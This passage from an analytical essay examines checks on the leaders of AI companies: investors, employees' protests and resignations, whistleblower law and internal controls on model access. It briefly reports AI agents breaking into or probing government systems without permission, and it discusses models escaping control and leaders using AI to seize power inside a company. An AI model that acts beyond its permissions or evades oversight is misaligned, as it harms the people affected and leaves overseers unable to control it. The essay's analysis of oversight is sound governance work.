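If one investor fully controls the company and owns 10 per cent of it and 5 per cent of the rival, then w, the weight the managers give to the rival's profits, is one half. They would count each dollar the rival lost as a loss of 50 cents. If the investor has no control, its control weight γ is zero and its holdings do not affect w.

In a 2018 paper, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied a related measure to US airlines and estimated that common ownership by large funds had raised ticket prices by about 3 to 7 per cent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the question in 2022 and found no such effect. They attributed the earlier result to the way the measure uses airlines' market shares, rather than to who owned or controlled the airlines. Researchers also disagree about how a fund with a few per cent of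 the votes would get managers to compete less.

Under O'Brien and Salop's formula, Amazon's investment in OpenAI should have little direct effect on Anthropic's decisions, because Amazon has almost no formal control over them. Google's stake in Anthropic gives Google itself a slight reason to compete less fiercely, even though it cannot tell Anthropic what to do. If Gemini takes $100 million of profit from Claude, Google loses $13.7 million through that stake.

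The airline research also fits AI suppliers poorly because they sell to the companies they invest in. A fund that owns two airlines loses when they spend heavily to win each other's passengers, so common ownership might slow a race between AI developers if their shared investors had no other business with them. But Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom sell computing or chips to developers and earn more when rivals try to outspend each other, so they may profit from speeding up the race. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of their supply contracts and their stakes, and nobody has published a good estimate.

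### When investors restrained a leader and when they helped one

Investors have restrained developers mainly over money and customers. Microsoft's exclusive rights limited where OpenAI could sell its models. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to arrange $40 billion for OpenAI, but could cut the amount to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. That condition put Altman under a deadline and made OpenAI eager to settle with the attorneys general. There is no public record of an investor or supplier stopping a frontier model because it was unsafe.

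Investors and cloud suppliers have more visibly strengthened leaders than restrained them. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped Sam Altman return in 2023, and Anthropic's shareholders approved the founders' 50.1 per cent vote in 2026. Brad Gerstner, who had publicly pressed Mark Zuckerberg to cut Meta's spending in 2022, backed Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 and praised the company's momentum. Investors usually accept weak rights in exchange for a stake in a company they expect to grow quickly. Suppliers also accept them because the company's leaders decide whose chips to buy.

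An investor with neither votes nor an important contract can do little except sell. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8 per cent of Anthropic for $500 million, in non-voting stock, and went bankrupt in November 2022 after its founder had misused customers' money. Its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Although FTX had been one of Anthropic's largest investors, its collapse did not change who ran the company. Non-voting stock protected Anthropic from a fraudulent investor, but it would also protect Anthropic's leaders from an investor who was right about their mistakes.

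Amazon and Google would find it harder to sell their shares. Their combined stake is worth more than three times what Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised in the public offering, and selling quickly would push the price down before they had finished. Each also sells computing to Anthropic and earns fees from Anthropic's customers. If either came to distrust Anthropic's leaders, it would probably begin by bargaining over the next computing contract, and outsiders might never learn what it had asked for.

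## Employees as a check on leaders, and what automation would change

Employees limit what the leaders of an AI company can do, even though most have few or no votes. A chief executive who wants to train a model or fulfil a military contract needs engineers to do the work. The engineers can refuse, leave for a competitor or tell outsiders what they know. AI that could do the same work would make leaders less dependent on their staff, and so might weaken this check.

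### Refusing, leaving and reporting

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints carry more weight when leaving is a real option. AI researchers have had that option for years, because few people have their skills and rival developers pay heavily for them. Those who leave also take their knowledge with them, as when a group of experienced researchers left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic, a competitor.

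One engineer's refusal usually does a company little harm, since a colleague can take over the task. Refusal works when many people join in, as 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, or when the person is very hard to replace. Reporting, by contrast, takes only one employee. Researchers often learn of a danger before the directors do, and their warnings, in Aghion and Tirole's model, make the board more likely to know enough to judge a proposal.

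### Military work at Google and OpenAI

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. By April 2018 nearly 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. They asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned in May.

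On 1 June Google told its staff that it would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019 (Bloomberg, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The staff had won most of what they wanted, at fairly low cost to the company. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2018.

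The next large protest failed. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 1,000 employees eventually signed a letter against the deal, but Google kept it and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying senior colleagues and drafting a framework of limits for government contracts, which he says was never evaluated.

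Other departures followed. A senior manager left in June, accusing Google's management of having lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

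Part of the difference is that a smaller share of employees signed. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, and nearly 5 per cent signed. It had about 190,000 at the start of 2026, and about half of one per cent signed. Some staff never heard of the 2026 letter. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made workers more cautious. Threatening to leave also carried less force, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Refusing the Pentagon had also become expensive, as Anthropic had found in February.

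OpenAI's employees achieved a little more. They objected to their company's own Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott may have mattered as much as the employees' objections. Google's contract drew less public attention, and legal experts thought its terms were weaker than OpenAI's.

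### A resignation over safety

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

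Within days Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Altman said he would match the commitment. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then announced that it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives this sequence but also lists another likely cause. That month several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems, including government websites. Coxon's resignation probably made the subject harder to ignore, but the incidents might have forced a response without it.

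Private warnings seem to have achieved less. *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

### When staff protect a leader

Employees can also use this power to keep a chief executive in office, as OpenAI's employees did when they brought Altman back in 2023. Anthropic's Class E shares give its employees a part in overruling the trust that elects most of the board, but employees at either company won't necessarily favour caution.

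Equity gives employees a reason not to challenge their leaders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a report from December 2024 that 400 OpenAI employees could each receive $10 million by selling shares. If an employee keeps $10 million of stock and delaying a model lowers the company's value by 2 per cent, that employee loses $200,000, while someone paid only a salary would lose nothing directly.

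More frequent share sales, or a stock-market listing, may make staff more independent. An employee with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign, whereas one with $10 million in shares that she cannot yet sell has to worry about what the company will do with them. But being able to sell also makes it easier for the most worried employees to leave, after which they have no influence inside the company.

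### What the law protects

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit press coverage, rather than the law, with making OpenAI back down. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers the signatories feared were not illegal.

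California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Breaches of the law, now including SB 53's own safety rules |
| SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| US securities law | Employees of listed companies | Fraud against investors |
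| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill in August 2026) | AI company staff | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public |

*Legal protection for people who report wrongdoing at AI companies.*

To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a researcher can rarely calculate such a figure in advance, so may stay silent. The law doesn't protect contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous abilities.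 An earlier draft of the bill did cover them, according to the California State Assembly.

The law is more useful to boards. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report a danger, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI's directors had no such system in 2023, when they relied on screenshots from one executive.

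Companies that retaliate face a state fine of only $10,000 per violation. An employee can also sue for damages, and the company may then have to prove that it acted for a legitimate reason. But not every employee who raises a concern could bring such a suit. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have covered her objection, because the harm she described was not one of the kinds of catastrophe the law lists.

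The law also did not cover Coxon's posts. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and makes contracts that forbid such reports unenforceable. It does not protect public warnings, the only kind that visibly influenced the industry in 2026.

Employees of SpaceX and Anthropic gained a further protection when the companies listed, in June and November respectively. Federal law forbids a listed company from punishing employees who report that it has misled investors. An employee who believed that a prospectus misdescribed the company's safety testing might be protected for reporting it, even if the danger itself was not illegal.

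### The argument that AI could replace this check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They mainly had governments in mind, but they expected the leaders of AI companies to be among the first people able to try. Inside a company, their reasoning rests on four premises:

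1. Leaders need the cooperation of many employees, and this restrains them.
2. AI will be able to do those employees' work.
3. The AI systems will follow orders that employees would refuse.
4. A few leaders can direct the most capable systems without others finding out or stopping them.

If all four hold, a chief executive and a few allies could run the company's most powerful models for their own purposes, whatever the staff thought.

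OpenAI's crisis strongly supports the claim that leaders need their employees' cooperation. The Google protests qualify it, because Pichai did not need the cooperation of the 1,000 people who objected in 2026 as long as the others kept working. Employees restrain leaders when most of them act together, which is rare.

AI has been replacing employees' work quickly. Pichai said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and a year later Amodei said it wrote about 90 per cent of the code for many teams at Anthropic. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

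The share of code that AI writes overstates how many people a company could do without, because engineers also choose what to build, check the result and decide what to do when an experiment fails. But employees can lose their leverage before AI can replace all of them. Suppose a mass resignation would cost a company $10 billion while it rebuilt its staff, and its leaders value a disputed contract at $3 billion. The leaders would give up the contract to prevent the resignation. If AI can do a fraction s of the departing employees' work and the loss shrinks in proportion, the resignation costs (1 − s) × $10 billion, which is less than the contract is worth once s passes 70 per cent.

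The few remaining employees gain leverage, however, if their work is essential. A company may have to stop if it cannot check whether a new model is safe to run, even if AI does everything else. OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, and if AI had done nine-tenths of their work, its leaders would still have needed about 77 people. Leaders could more easily select a group that small for loyalty and pay it generously, but each member would be harder to overrule. Partial automation of this kind seems more relevant to the next few years than complete replacement, and the protests suggest that it has begun. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing staff numbers across the industry and making protests harder to organise.

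The evidence on whether AI systems obey is mixed. AI agents that break into government websites without permission are unreliable, so a leader who replaced staff with them would be taking a serious risk. But this kind of disobedience is not a safeguard, because it does not depend on whether the order was wrong. Developers also train models to refuse some harmful requests, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. According to Turner, Google's Pentagon contract commits the company to modify safety filters at the government's request. By contrast, a leader has to persuade, threaten or replace an engineer who objects, and colleagues may notice.

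Leaders already have models that the public does not, because developers test and use new ones internally before release. Keeping secrets from their own staff is harder, because training and running a large model takes many people. But a company can still hide what the work is for. Google never clearly told its employees about the 2026 contract, and in 2018 it tried to hide its role in Maven behind a contractor. Automation would also leave fewer people in a position to notice what leaders are doing, and whistleblower laws can only protect employees who know something to report.

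No public evidence shows a leader directing a company's best models without the staff who run them, so the full conclusion does not yet hold. But developments have been fastest on the premise that once looked most speculative, that AI could do the employees' work.

### Suppliers, governments and boards

People outside the company could still limit what its leaders do. Cloud suppliers, for example, could cut off its computing power, but they usually cannot tell what a customer's model is doing, and they earn more when it does more. Outside suppliers would also have less leverage over Google and SpaceX, which own much of the computing power they use.

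Governments are a stronger check than employees because they can seize computers and prosecute executives. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which might put California's protections at risk. A power to block releases might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Officials may also want the same thing as the company's leader. In the disputes over military AI, the government asked for fewer restrictions while employees asked for more.

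Automation could also help the people who supervise executives. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that could judge one proposal in five accepted its executives' choice in 72 per cent of cases. If AI advisers let it judge three in five, it would make its own choice in 60 per cent of cases and accept theirs in 36 per cent. This assumes that the directors' advisers are independent, which they would not be if the board relied on the company's own model, because the executives control it.

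### Who controls access to internal models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set rules for model use that also bind senior executives, keep records of that use, share access to the strongest capabilities and let outsiders inspect the systems. A board that adopts these measures has to decide who can waive them.

A log of how executives use an unreleased model is of little use unless someone they cannot dismiss reads it. At Anthropic, the directors the trust appoints could read it, and at OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder can replace any director who asks awkward questions, so the log would have to go to someone outside the company as well.

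Divided access would apply Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing and approving to the use of AI models. If a chief executive wanted to run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on a confidential project, two people who did not report to each other would have to agree, one of them from outside management. This would slow some legitimate work. The board would also have to set the threshold for requiring approval high enough that the approvers did not get hundreds of routine requests, which people soon stop reading.

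Rules on internal deployment are needed because many safeguards take effect only when a company releases a model. SB 53 originally would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, but legislators removed that requirement, and the state now receives confidential summaries. A board could require its own approval before a new model begins doing the company's research, and tell shareholders how often it had refused.

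Outside auditors could replace some of the witnesses that automation removes. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. California had passed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month to certify evaluators and register auditors. Anthropic plans to go further than an occasional audit by placing evaluators inside the company, and Mowshowitz expects it to proceed even if rivals do not follow.

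Such evaluators would see much of what employees see but wouldn't own stock that rises with each release. Their independence would depend on who chose them, who paid them and who could end their access. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory's leaders could withdraw. If a company's founder controls the board, probably only a law or a binding agreement with an outside body could stop the founder from replacing an evaluator who reported something unwelcome.
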